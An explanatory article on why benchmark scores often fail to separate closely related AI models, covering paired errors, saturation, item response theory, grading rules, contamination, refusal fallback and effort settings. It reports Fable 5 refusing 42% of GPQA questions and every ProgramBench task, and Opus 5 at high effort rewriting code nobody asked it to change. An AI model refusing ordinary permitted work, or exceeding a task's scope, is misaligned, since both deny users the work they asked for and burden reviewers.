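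Many pairs of models disagree on more than 39 of 500 items. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that on most benchmarks the paired standard error was about as large as the standard error of one model's own score. In this example, that would be 1.8 points, which corresponds to about 80 disagreements. Sibling models may resemble each other more than most pairs do, but in *WatchPoint*, even repeated runs of the same model differed at a rate equivalent to about 57 items in 500. On agent tasks with one attempt each, 39 disagreements would be unusually few.

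This calculation requires the results for every item. A reader who has only two totals and their margins must use the weaker unpaired comparison. For example, Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.1 by 4.9 points on APEX-Agents. If Mercor's five-point margins are 95% intervals, the unpaired standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, so the lead could be chance. Item-level results might still show that it is real.

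### How many items a one-point gap needs

Power is the probability that a test will find a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. If the true gap between the two models in the example is one point, a paired test with 500 items has a power of about 13%, so it would miss the gap about seven times out of eight. Testers usually aim for 80%. In its simplest form, Miller's formula for the number of items is:

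*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / gap²

Here *v* is the variance of the item differences, 0.0779 in the paired example. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate, and the 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a gap of one point, or 0.01, requires roughly 6,100 paired items. If each model answers a separate set of items, *v* becomes 0.16 + 0.154, and each model needs about 24,600 items.

The table gives the same calculation for larger gaps, starting from a score of 80%. The middle column uses Wang's rule of thumb for the variance.

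| True gap | Paired, 39 disagreements per 500 items | Paired, Wang's rule of thumb | Separate tests, items per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,100 | 12,600 | 24,600 |
| 2 points | 1,500 | 3,100 | 6,000 |
| 3 points | 670 | 1,400 | 2,600 |
| 5 points | 240 | 500 | 900 |

Agent benchmarks have far fewer items than the first row requires. Wang notes that the leading ones often have fewer than 1,000, and that Terminal-Bench had fewer than 100. A test of 500 items can reliably detect gaps of about 3.5 points in the favourable paired case, and 7 points with separate samples.

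Running each item several times is another way to gain precision. Miller divides the variance into parts:

*v* = *ω*² + *σ*<sub>A</sub>² / *K*<sub>A</sub> + *σ*<sub>B</sub>² / *K*<sub>B</sub>

The first term, *ω*², is how much the true difference between models A and B varies from item to item. The other two terms are each model's variation between attempts at the same item, divided by *K*, the number of attempts per item. Extra attempts shrink those two terms but leave *ω*² unchanged, so at some point only new items make the measured gap more precise.

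Wang found that variation between attempts usually accounted for most of the noise in paired comparisons, so averaging over repeated attempts can reduce the noise a great deal. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, a typical pair of models scoring around 50% needed a gap of 8 points to be statistically significant, even with pairing. Averaging over many attempts reduced the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

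Detecting a small gap takes a lot of computation when every attempt is a long agent task. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a one-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified with 80% power takes 36 complete runs per model at the median variation they observed. Detecting a two-point improvement takes 9. The result applies only to the benchmark's 500 problems, so a lead that holds over 36 runs could still disappear on a different 500.

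Wang makes this objection to Terminal-Bench's error bars, which its makers calculated from run-to-run variation alone. The first two entries in Snorkel AI's top-ten list for version 2.0 score 84.7% and 84.5%, with margins of 2.1 and 2.6 points. If those margins were calculated the same way, they show how much the scores would change if the same tasks were run again. The scores could change more on a new set of similar tasks.

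A composite index is steadier than any of its parts because some of the errors cancel. Suppose an index gives equal weight to nine benchmarks, and the difference between two sibling models has an independent standard error of 2.5 points on each. The standard error of the difference on the index is then 2.5 / √9, or about 0.8 points. A one-point gap on the index would still not be statistically significant, but it would be better evidence than a one-point gap on a single benchmark. Rounding adds uncertainty, because scores of 61 and 60 could come from unrounded scores that differ by almost nothing or by almost two points.

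### When the whole top of a leaderboard is within error

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use the standard error to measure saturation. They take the five best scores on a benchmark and calculate:

*R* = (highest score − fifth-highest score) / standard error of that difference

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

If the top five models score the same, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the scores spread out relative to their error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

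One of their examples is MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2%, and Claude Opus 4 was fifth with 98.2%. The paper gives the range as 1.00, in percentage points, next to a standard error of 0.0338, which is a fraction. Dividing one figure by the other as printed gives an *R* of about 30 and an index of practically zero, as if the benchmark separated the models perfectly. With both as fractions, the calculation is:

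*R* = 0.01 / 0.0338 ≈ 0.30

saturation index = exp(−0.30²) ≈ 0.92

MATH-500 is therefore very highly saturated on this measure. An error of 3.4 points is large for 500 items and scores close to 100%. It is that large because Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root, about 22, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating their results. With all 500 items, the error would be 0.7 points and the index about 0.14, which they would class as low saturation. Yet the gap between first and fifth place would still be only 1.4 standard errors, too small to be significant. The index is more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether two models differ.

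Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. These counts depend heavily on the square-root rule. When the researchers used the full number of items instead, the benchmarks ranked similarly (correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category.

Age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age also stood out in an analysis of all the factors together. Larger tests were less saturated, but this partly follows from how the index is calculated, because more items mean a smaller standard error and a larger *R*. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks did this.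 Benchmarks written by experts tended to be less saturated than others of similar age.

The top models can have nearly the same score even when that score isn't near 100%. On LiveBench, the best models scored about 79%, but the index was 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation because better models might spread the scores out again.

Terminal-Bench's makers now remove any item that all the latest models solve in five out of five attempts. This widens the gap in points but increases the standard error in the same proportion, so the lead is no more certain than before.

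### What "no significant difference" means

A non-significant result means chance could plausibly have produced a gap of that size between equally good models. It does not show that the models are equal. The interval in the paired example includes zero, but it also includes a three-point lead for the second model. To show that two models are practically equal, a tester must choose in advance the largest gap that would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin of zero. This method is called equivalence testing. With a one-point margin, the 500-item test could not show equivalence even if both models scored the same, because its interval would still extend about 2.4 points each way.

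A significant difference can also be too small to matter. With 100,000 items and the same rate of disagreement, a gap of 0.3 points would be significant, but few customers would notice it. A larger gap is not always more certain. In Miller's invented example of two models, one leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 items, which is significant. The other leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 points on MGSM, but neither lead is significant, because HumanEval has too few items and the items in MGSM are translations of the same problems.

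Several small gaps can be convincing together if they all favor the same model. If two equal models took eight independent tests, one of them would win all eight only once in 128 times. Winning every test in a company's launch table is weaker evidence, because the company chooses the tests and several may measure much the same skill. In 20 comparisons between equal models, an average of one will also be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

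All these calculations concern average scores, but models with the same average can differ in how consistently they solve each item. A model that always solves the same half of a benchmark and a model that has an even chance on every item both average 50%. Over five attempts, the first solves half the items every time, while the second solves only about 3% of them every time. Real models fall between these extremes. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, the programming model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

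## Why do tests shrink a real difference between siblings?

A benchmark can give two sibling models nearly the same score even when one is more able than the other. Running it again won't help if the cause is the content of the items or how the grader counts the answers.

### Items that are too easy or too hard

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, describes how a test-taker's ability and an item's properties determine the chance of a correct answer. A common version uses this formula:

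*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

*P* is the probability that a model solves an item. The model's ability, *θ* (theta), and the item's difficulty, *b*, are on the same scale, and a model has an even chance of solving an item whose difficulty equals its ability. The item's discrimination, *a*, measures how strongly it separates stronger from weaker models. A larger *a* means that the chance of success rises more steeply with ability near the item's difficulty. exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

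Take two siblings with abilities of 3.0 and 3.5, and an item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0:

weaker sibling: *P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−3.0)) ≈ 0.953

stronger sibling: *P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−3.5)) ≈ 0.971

The gap is 1.8 points. The same two models are much further apart on an item whose difficulty lies between their abilities:

| Item difficulty | Weaker sibling | Stronger sibling | Gap in points |
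|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 81.8% | 8.7 |
| 3.25 | 43.8% | 56.2% | 12.4 |
| 4.5 | 18.2% | 26.9% | 8.7 |
| 6.5 | 2.9% | 4.7% | 1.8 |

Real tests mix items of many difficulties. If 80% of the items have a difficulty of 0, 10% a difficulty of 3.25 and 10% a difficulty of 6.5, the siblings score 80.9% and 83.8%. Nine in ten items barely separate this pair, even though scores in the low eighties seem to leave plenty of room for a better model to score higher.

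Items near the models' ability are also noisier, because each attempt could easily go either way, but they are still more useful. Statisticians use a quantity called information, *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), to measure how precisely an item locates a model's ability. For a model with an ability of 3.25, the item of difficulty 3.25 provides 0.25 units and the item of difficulty 0 provides 0.036. About seven of the easy items would therefore provide as much information as one well-matched item.

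In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) applied this method to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. They gave 29 models its 513 multiple-choice questions that need no images. All 29 models missed the same 85 questions, so those could not separate them. The other 428 gave the most information about models of middling ability and much less about the strongest. With so few models, the estimates for individual questions were unstable, but the broad pattern held when they repeated the calculation from different starting points.

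Test items can also be too easy. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analyses the results of 72 models released after June 2024 on 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. It finds that a substantial share of the items were very easy for these models.

### Hard items that separate nobody

A difficult item can still separate the siblings poorly if its discrimination is low. If the item of difficulty 3.25 had a discrimination of 0.2 instead of 1, the gap between the siblings would be only 2.5 points. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in MMLU, the older test on which MMLU-Pro builds, average discrimination is lowest in college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics. These subjects were relatively hard for the models, but high school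 psychology and government separated the models better. Sharma and colleagues also found that engineering questions in Humanity's Last Exam had the highest median difficulty but the lowest median discrimination.

A simpler way to measure discrimination is to correlate models' results on one item with their scores on the rest of the test. The analysis of item-level data found one MMLU item with a correlation of 0.84, so models that answered it correctly tended to do well on the other items too. Two other items had correlations near zero or below, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these. Such items may have an ambiguous question or a wrong answer in the key.

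A highly discriminating item separates the siblings well only if its difficulty is close to their ability. With *a* = 2, the well-matched item separates them by 24.5 points, but the item of difficulty 0 separates them by only 0.2. The same trade-off applies to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI plots expected scores against general capability and notes that benchmarks with steep curves are likely to saturate quickly, while those with shallower curves can separate models over a wider range.

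### Two models that tied on one test and not on another

*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the official release of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model whose weights anyone can download, with a version the researchers had trained further on materials science, mostly research papers. On MaScQA, a set of 650 questions from a graduate entrance examination, the two scored 94.8% and 94.9%, a difference of about one question.

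The researchers also built FrontierMat, a benchmark of 330 problems from current materials research. In a typical problem, the model reads a description of a real experiment and has to infer a withheld result. The official model scored 36.7% and the adapted one 55.4%, a gap of 18.7 points. The adapted model also led by 8.6 points on MSQA and 14.0 points on MatSciBench, two other materials tests.

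The item response formula gives a rough estimate of how much of this the examination's easiness can explain. If every FrontierMat item had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, scores of 36.7% and 55.4% would correspond to an ability gap of 0.76. With the same gap, on an examination where the weaker model scores 94.8%, the stronger one would score about 97.5%. The 18.7-point lead would shrink to less than 3 points, or about 18 questions. The actual lead was smaller still. Perhaps some examination questions have faulty answers that no model can match, or the extra training taught the model things the examination doesn't cover.

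This pair has an advantage over Opus and Fable because the researchers disclose what the extra training involved. However, the two models are not commercial siblings, and the team that trained the better one also wrote the test.

The scores of OpenAI's sibling models did not differ significantly even on this hard test. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% and GPT-6 Sol 51.4%. Chen and colleagues' main analysis covered five general-purpose models, including these two and Claude Opus 5.5. All five got 105 of the problems exactly right, and none got another 129 exactly right. That left only 96 problems that some models solved and others didn't.

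### Strengths and weaknesses that cancel

Averaging can hide large differences even when each item works well. Here are invented scores for two siblings on four equally weighted tests:

| Test | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair | 80 | 72 | A by 8 |
| Office documents | 74 | 68 | A by 6 |
| Long research tasks | 60 | 70 | B by 10 |
| Factual recall | 66 | 70 | B by 4 |
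| Average | 70 | 70 | none |

A software firm that uses the model 70% of the time for code repair and 10% for each of the other tasks should weight the tests by those shares. Model A then leads 76 to 71.2. For a laboratory that uses the model 70% of the time for long research tasks, Model B leads 70 to 64.

Differences between the published scores of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with looser safeguards, cancel in a similar way. Mowshowitz lists results with and without tools on RiemannBench, BenchCAD (computer-aided design), Chartography (charts) and GDP.pdf (professional documents). With tools, Opus 5 led on BenchCAD by 82 to 68. Without tools, Mythos 5 led on Chartography by 36 to 30. The eight scores average 67.25 for Opus 5 and 66.25 for Mythos 5, so the models would be one point apart on an index that averaged these results.

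An average score hides less when models that are good at one skill also tend to be good at others. If the model that was better at programming were always better at math too, one number would be enough to compare two models. Epoch AI compared the model rankings from 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. For benchmarks in different categories, the median was still 0.68.

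Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the patterns behind this agreement using principal components, which are weighted sums of benchmark scores. The first component captures as much of the variation among models as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. The first accounted for about half the variance. Every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model high on this component tends to do well across the benchmarks. Epoch calls it general capability.

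The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of agents that work in offices, on computer desktops or in the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to tests of vision and very advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

That component describes a difference between companies. Two Claude siblings would probably both score high on it, so it might not separate Opus from Fable either. Their differences could lie in the remaining components, which Epoch couldn't tell from noise, or in skills that none of the benchmarks test. The analysis also predates both models, and it estimates missing scores from those of similar models, which may shrink some of the differences between related models.

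The general factor may also look stronger in such data than it would among siblings. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Opus 5 and Fable 5 came out about six weeks apart, so general progress over the years affects their comparison less, and their individual strengths should matter more.

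Researchers disagree about how many distinct abilities benchmark scores reflect. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor. Sharma and colleagues found one dominant factor in Humanity's Last Exam, where subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main components of the answers. Their simulations suggest that the analysis would have detected clearly separate abilities in different subjects, though it could have missed small ones. A higher chemistry subscore on that test is therefore weak evidence that one sibling is better at chemistry than the other.

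### What pass or fail leaves out

A grader that records only success or failure gives the same credit to excellent work and to work that barely passes. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures what this leaves out in programming. It uses patches (proposed changes to a program) that five models wrote for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a patch passes if the patched software passes a set of automated tests.

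METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the benchmark's open-source projects. They reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave a reason.

When the maintainers reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. After METR adjusted the models' results for this, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 points below the automated score on average, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

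Three of the models scored almost the same on the automated tests. Claude Opus 4 passed 60 of the 95 tasks, GPT-5 passed 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 63. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which includes style and keeping to a project's standards. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 are the closest the study comes to a sibling pair, and METR found that the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. A customer who saw only the automated scores would have missed most of that improvement.

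Passing more tests can also overstate an improvement. Opus 4 passed nine more tasks than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. In many of its attempts, Opus 4 passed tests that Sonnet 3.7 had failed, but did so with poor code.

The study covers one harness and older models, and the models couldn't revise their work after feedback as a human programmer would. The difference in quality between newer siblings might be smaller or larger.

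Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from open-source projects often check one specific change, so they can reject other valid solutions. In a small sample, METR found this problem on only one of 27 tasks.

Changing what the grader counts can even reverse the ranking of siblings. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5 scored 73.4% and Mythos 5 70.3% on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers. With a penalty for long answers, Mythos led 66% to 60%. A doctor who needs a quick answer and one who wants every detail could reasonably prefer different models.

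### Common training and public tests

Sibling models may learn from much of the same data, although Anthropic and OpenAI disclose too little for outsiders to check. If shared training leads two models to fail the same items, those items can't show a difference between them. If two siblings get different results on only 39 of 500 items, their scores can differ by at most 7.8 points.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had guessed at random. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy and other factors, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and 2.2 points higher in a second set of 71 models. More accurate models also shared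 more errors, even when different companies had built them.

The family effect looks small in newer models too. Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 models from nine companies. On a mix of nearly saturated tests, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.528 within a family and 0.459 across families. On MMLU-Pro, it was 0.402 within a family and 0.380 across families. Most of the correlation was therefore also present between models from different families.

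Models from one family also tend to act alike when they use tools. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compares the actions of several pairs of models on 50 tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similarity of 87.2%, while DeepSeek-R1 and Sonnet 4.5, which come from different companies, had a similarity of 81.1%. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares the one-word answers of 105 models. Of 93 models, 56 answered most like a relative, when about 43 would be expected by chance. But no single pair stood out once the analysis allowed for each model's general habits.

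This evidence shows that related models resemble each other somewhat more than unrelated ones do. Related models could be just as similar in ordinary work, so the evidence doesn't show that benchmarks hide differences between them.

For a test to hide a difference in this way, the weaker sibling must do better on it than its general ability would suggest. This could happen if a company trains its models on tasks that resemble a well-known public benchmark, or if test questions or their answers end up in the training data, which is called contamination. If both siblings remember a coding problem, their results on it are little help in judging which is the better programmer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a newer one.

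The best evidence on a sibling pair comes from interactive puzzle games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* puts the company's Fable-class models at around 20% on that test, about ten points behind Opus 5. But on Guanghan Ning's private Witness games, Opus 5 scored 43.4 and was statistically tied with Fable 5.

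Ning thought this was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from the genre, because it stated the hidden rules of a conventional game before its first move but scored below the older Opus 4.8 on a less familiar one. Greg Kamradt, a researcher behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result could be an isolated weakness, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, which runs the public test, credits Opus 5's result on it to better reasoning.

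Ning's explanation for the measured scores is conjecture, because Anthropic has not said what caused the gain and Witness cannot show what was in the training data. If Ning is right, training for the format gave the cheaper model a lead on the public test that it did not have on unfamiliar games. The same kind of training could have closed the gap on a test where Fable would otherwise have been ahead.

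Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic concentrated Opus 5's training on bounded tasks and on work as a subagent, partly to limit its skill at cyberattacks, though he has no direct evidence of this. Such training would suit benchmarks made of contained tasks and would fit his impression that Opus 5 is weaker at running a whole project. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear benefit from keeping test questions private, which is slight evidence against leaked questions as a general cause of similar scores.

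### When a harder test exaggerates the gap

The siblings with abilities of 3.0 and 3.5 are equally far apart whether the test shows a gap of 1.8 points or 12.4. A customer whose tasks all have a difficulty of 0 would gain little from the better model, and the 12.4-point gap would exaggerate the benefit of paying more for it. But a small gap can matter to someone with many tasks. Out of 10,000 customer messages of that difficulty, the weaker sibling would fail on about 470 and the stronger one on about 290.

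Strict grading can also turn a small difference in quality into a large one. On the Legal Agent Benchmark from the company Harvey AI, Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5 met 94% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 23% of tasks. If each task had 25 independent criteria, a model with a 94% chance of meeting each one would complete about 21% of tasks perfectly, and a model with a 95% chance would complete about 28%, so a one-point difference would grow to more than six points. Whether that exaggerates the difference depends on how much one missed criterion harms the work.

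The gap on FrontierMat partly reflects strict grading too. Most of its problems have several correct options, and a model that selects even one wrong option scores zero. A cautious model can beat one that knows just as much but selects too many options. Four of the five general-purpose models chose all the correct options but added at least one wrong one on 35% to 49% of these problems. The adapted Qwen model did so on only 5%.

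The two Qwen models differed by 22.2 points on the problems with several correct options. If that figure follows the benchmark's usual scoring rule, they differed by about 10 points on the single-answer problems. Judging how many options to select can be useful in research, but it isn't the same as knowing more about materials.

Some tests separate models by a habit unrelated to the intended skill. One part of bAbI, an older benchmark, tests basic deduction by asking which animal another animal is afraid of. The analysis of item-level data found that the 1,000 items in this part fell into three groups by answer, such as "sheep" or "wolf". Models' scores depended partly on which animals they tended to name, so a large gap on this test doesn't necessarily mean one model is better at deduction.

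The two Qwen models differed much less outside materials science than they did on FrontierMat. They averaged 79.0% and 79.8% on six general benchmarks, and the adapted model scored 2.3 points lower on MMLU.

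## How much does the score depend on how the model was run?

Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One, 93.18%, ranked second on its leaderboard, and the other, 55.56%, ranked 94th. The scores differed only in how Vals AI counted the questions that Fable 5 refused to answer.

A published score measures a model in one set-up, which includes its safeguards, effort setting, budget, harness and prompt. Changing any of these can move the score by more than the gap between two closely related models.

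### When another model answers some of the questions

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 in June. When Claude Code passed a flagged prompt to Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch only in a separate log, so evaluators who read only the answers couldn't tell which model had written them. The API returned a refusal for a flagged prompt, and the evaluator could then retry it on Opus 4.8 or count the task as failed.

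Evaluators made different choices. Artificial Analysis included the answers from Opus 4.8 and published one blended score. Vals AI published scores with and without those answers. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have exposed its private questions.

The problem affected Fable much more than Opus. Vals AI, quoted by Mowshowitz, found that Fable 5 refused 42% of GPQA questions and every task in ProgramBench, while Opus 5 refused none in either. The effect of fallback on a score is simple to calculate. If *f* is the share of items that go to the other model:

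blended score = (1 − *f*) × main model's pass rate + *f* × fallback model's pass rate

Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback on 9% of tasks in Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose a model would pass 80% of a test, but 9% of the items go to a model that passes only 60%:

blended score = 0.91 × 80 + 0.09 × 60 = 78.2

The score drops by 1.8 points, more than the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures instead, the score drops by 7.2 points.

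On GPQA, Fable 5 answered 58% of the questions itself. It scored 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, so it got about 96% of the questions it answered right. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, got about 90% of the rest right. The 55.56% score is a poor measure of Fable's knowledge of science, but it does reflect the results a developer would get on such questions without a fallback.

The counting rule can also decide which sibling comes first. Vals AI (2026) scored Opus 5 both ways on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Vals AI later did the same for Fable 5.1:

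| Model | Fallback answers accepted | Fallback counted as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Opus 5 | 84.64% | 81.27% |

Fable leads under one rule and Opus under the other. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and Vals AI ran Fable at max effort but Opus at high effort.

On Frontier-Bench, where Opus 5 had a large lead, fallback probably explains part of it. In Anthropic's own run, Opus 5 scored 44.4% and Fable 5 scored 33.7%. Classifiers intervened in 26% of Fable's trials and 4% of Opus's, and Opus 4.8, which scored 18.7% by itself, took over the flagged requests. If the flagged trials were of average difficulty and went as they would have with Opus 4.8 alone, the two models' pass rates on the remaining trials would be:

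Fable 5: (33.7 − 0.26 × 18.7) / 0.74 ≈ 39.0%

Opus 5: (44.4 − 0.04 × 18.7) / 0.96 ≈ 45.5%

The gap shrinks from 10.7 points to 6.5. This is a rough estimate, because Fable did some of the work in the flagged trials and those tasks may have been unusually hard.

Fallback can completely hide a difference between two models when one falls back to the other. For example, Fable 5.1 sometimes falls back to Opus 5. In a comparison of the two, any item that Opus 5 answers in both runs can't show a difference between them, except by chance.

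A company can also change the classifiers without changing the model. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after the suspension, it added a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on APEX-SWE, a programming benchmark, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involved diagnosing faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On APEX-Agents, a professional services benchmark, Fable 5 solved 243 of 480 tasks, down from 246. Mercor attributes the loss to the classifier. The pattern fits that explanation, but an outside comparison can't prove that Anthropic changed nothing else.

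### Why the budget can pick the winner

The effort setting can have an even larger effect. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra at 43 on low effort and 57 on max, while the average time per task rose from 3.1 to 19.2 minutes. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper and closely related model, was only one point behind Astra in the comparison at the top of the index.

A score-against-cost curve shows what a model achieves at each level of spending. Testers run the model at several effort settings and plot each score against the average cost of a task. Artificial Analysis provides the figures for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on version 4.3.2 of its index:

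| Effort | Fable 5.1 score | Fable 5.1 cost per task | Opus 5 score | Opus 5 cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | $2.37 | 39 | $1.10 |
| Medium | 49 | $2.98 | 45 | $2.19 |
| High | 51 | $3.91 | 48 | $3.61 |
| Xhigh | 53 | $5.98 | 50 | $4.88 |
| Max | 53 | $7.63 | 51 | $5.86 |

The gap between the models is two points at max effort and eight at low effort. But two models on the same setting may do very different amounts of work, so comparing them at the same cost is often more useful. Opus 5 at max and Fable 5.1 at high both score 51, but Fable costs a third less despite its higher price per token. Only Opus 5 can be run for less than $2.37 per task. Above that, Fable scores higher at every cost.

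On several other tests, which model scores higher depends on the budget. Mowshowitz found that on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, Opus 5 did better at low budgets and Fable 5 did better at the highest ones. Opus 5 could also do worse when its budget was too large. He saw a similar pattern between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on Chartography and GDP.pdf, where Opus 5 did better at lower spending and Mythos 5 pulled slightly ahead at higher spending.

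Curves like these can cross if the cheaper model improves quickly with the first few dollars but has a lower ceiling. A simple invented model shows how:

score = ceiling × (1 − exp(−budget / *c*))

Here *c* is the amount of money that takes the model about 63% of the way to its ceiling. Suppose the cheaper sibling has a ceiling of 80 and a *c* of $2.50. The more expensive one has a ceiling of 86 but, at twice the price per token, a *c* of $5:

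| Budget per task | Cheaper sibling | More expensive sibling |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 69.2 | 54.4 |
| $10 | 78.5 | 74.4 |
| $15 | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| $20 | 80.0 | 84.4 |

The curves cross at about $13, where the two models would seem equally good. A tester with a $10 limit would report a four-point lead for the cheaper model, while one with a $20 limit would report the same lead for the other.

Some siblings' curves of score against cost don't cross. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 beat every other model at any given cost, and passed Fable 5's best result at just over a third of the cost. On BenchCAD, Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 grew with the budget. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every effort level of Terra, one of its two siblings in that older OpenAI family, Sol or Luna, offered a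 better trade-off between intelligence and cost.

The cost of running a model can also change when the model itself doesn't. Much of an agent's input is text that the server has already processed and stored, and Anthropic charges a lower "cache" price for it. Anthropic cut that price by 75% with Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis calculated that without the cut, an index task at max effort would have cost about $5.16 instead of $3.76.

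### When more effort lowers the score

More effort usually raises a score or leaves it about the same, but on FrontierCode, Opus 5 did worse at effort settings above high. On the main set of 100 tasks, it got its best score, 53.4%, at medium effort.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose grader checks scope as well as correctness and code quality. The grader can limit which files the model changes, how many lines it changes and where in a file it changes them. A patch that breaks a rule the project's maintainer considers essential scores zero, even if the code works.

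At higher effort, Opus 5 tended to improve code that nobody had asked it to change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* describes an example from Cheng-Yuan Lee, one of FrontierCode's developers. Opus 5 solved a task at low effort by changing one character, but when it solved the same task at xhigh effort, it also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code.

Anthropic found that a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task recovered performance on most of the affected tasks. This suggests that Opus 5 could do the work and that the problem was mainly its tendency to do too much. That tendency still matters to customers, because someone has to review the extra 34 lines. Users also complained that Opus 5 over-engineered things. Anthropic's official scores come from runs without the extra instruction.

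FrontierCode reports each model at its best effort setting, which hides most of this problem. Opus 5 scored 53.4%, almost the same as Fable 5's 53.5%, but a customer who runs Opus 5 at max effort would get worse results. Choosing the best of several settings also slightly inflates the scores. If five settings were equally good, the highest of their measured scores would be about 1.2 standard errors above the true value on average.

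A small drop at max effort doesn't always have this cause. In Anthropic's run of Frontier-Bench, Opus 5 scored 44.4% at xhigh and 43% at max. The benchmark has 74 tasks, so the difference is about one task, and Anthropic considers it noise.

### Old instructions and new models

A harness or prompt that suited one model can make the next one perform worse. Mowshowitz reports that Dan Shipper of Every, a media company that reviews AI models, found Opus 5 "hard to love". Every's existing complex, detailed workflows often made Opus 5 stop early or miss instructions. It did better when the team started from scratch, and often behaved better at low or medium effort.

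Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* gives advice that could explain some of this. The guide says that Opus 5 works well with prompts written for Opus 4.8, but it also recommends several changes:

- Remove instructions to double-check work, because Opus 5 already does this and repeating it wastes tokens.
- For narrow tasks, tell the model to deliver only what the user asked for.
- Limit when it can hand work to subagents, which it does more readily than earlier models.
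- Test the effort settings again instead of keeping the old ones.

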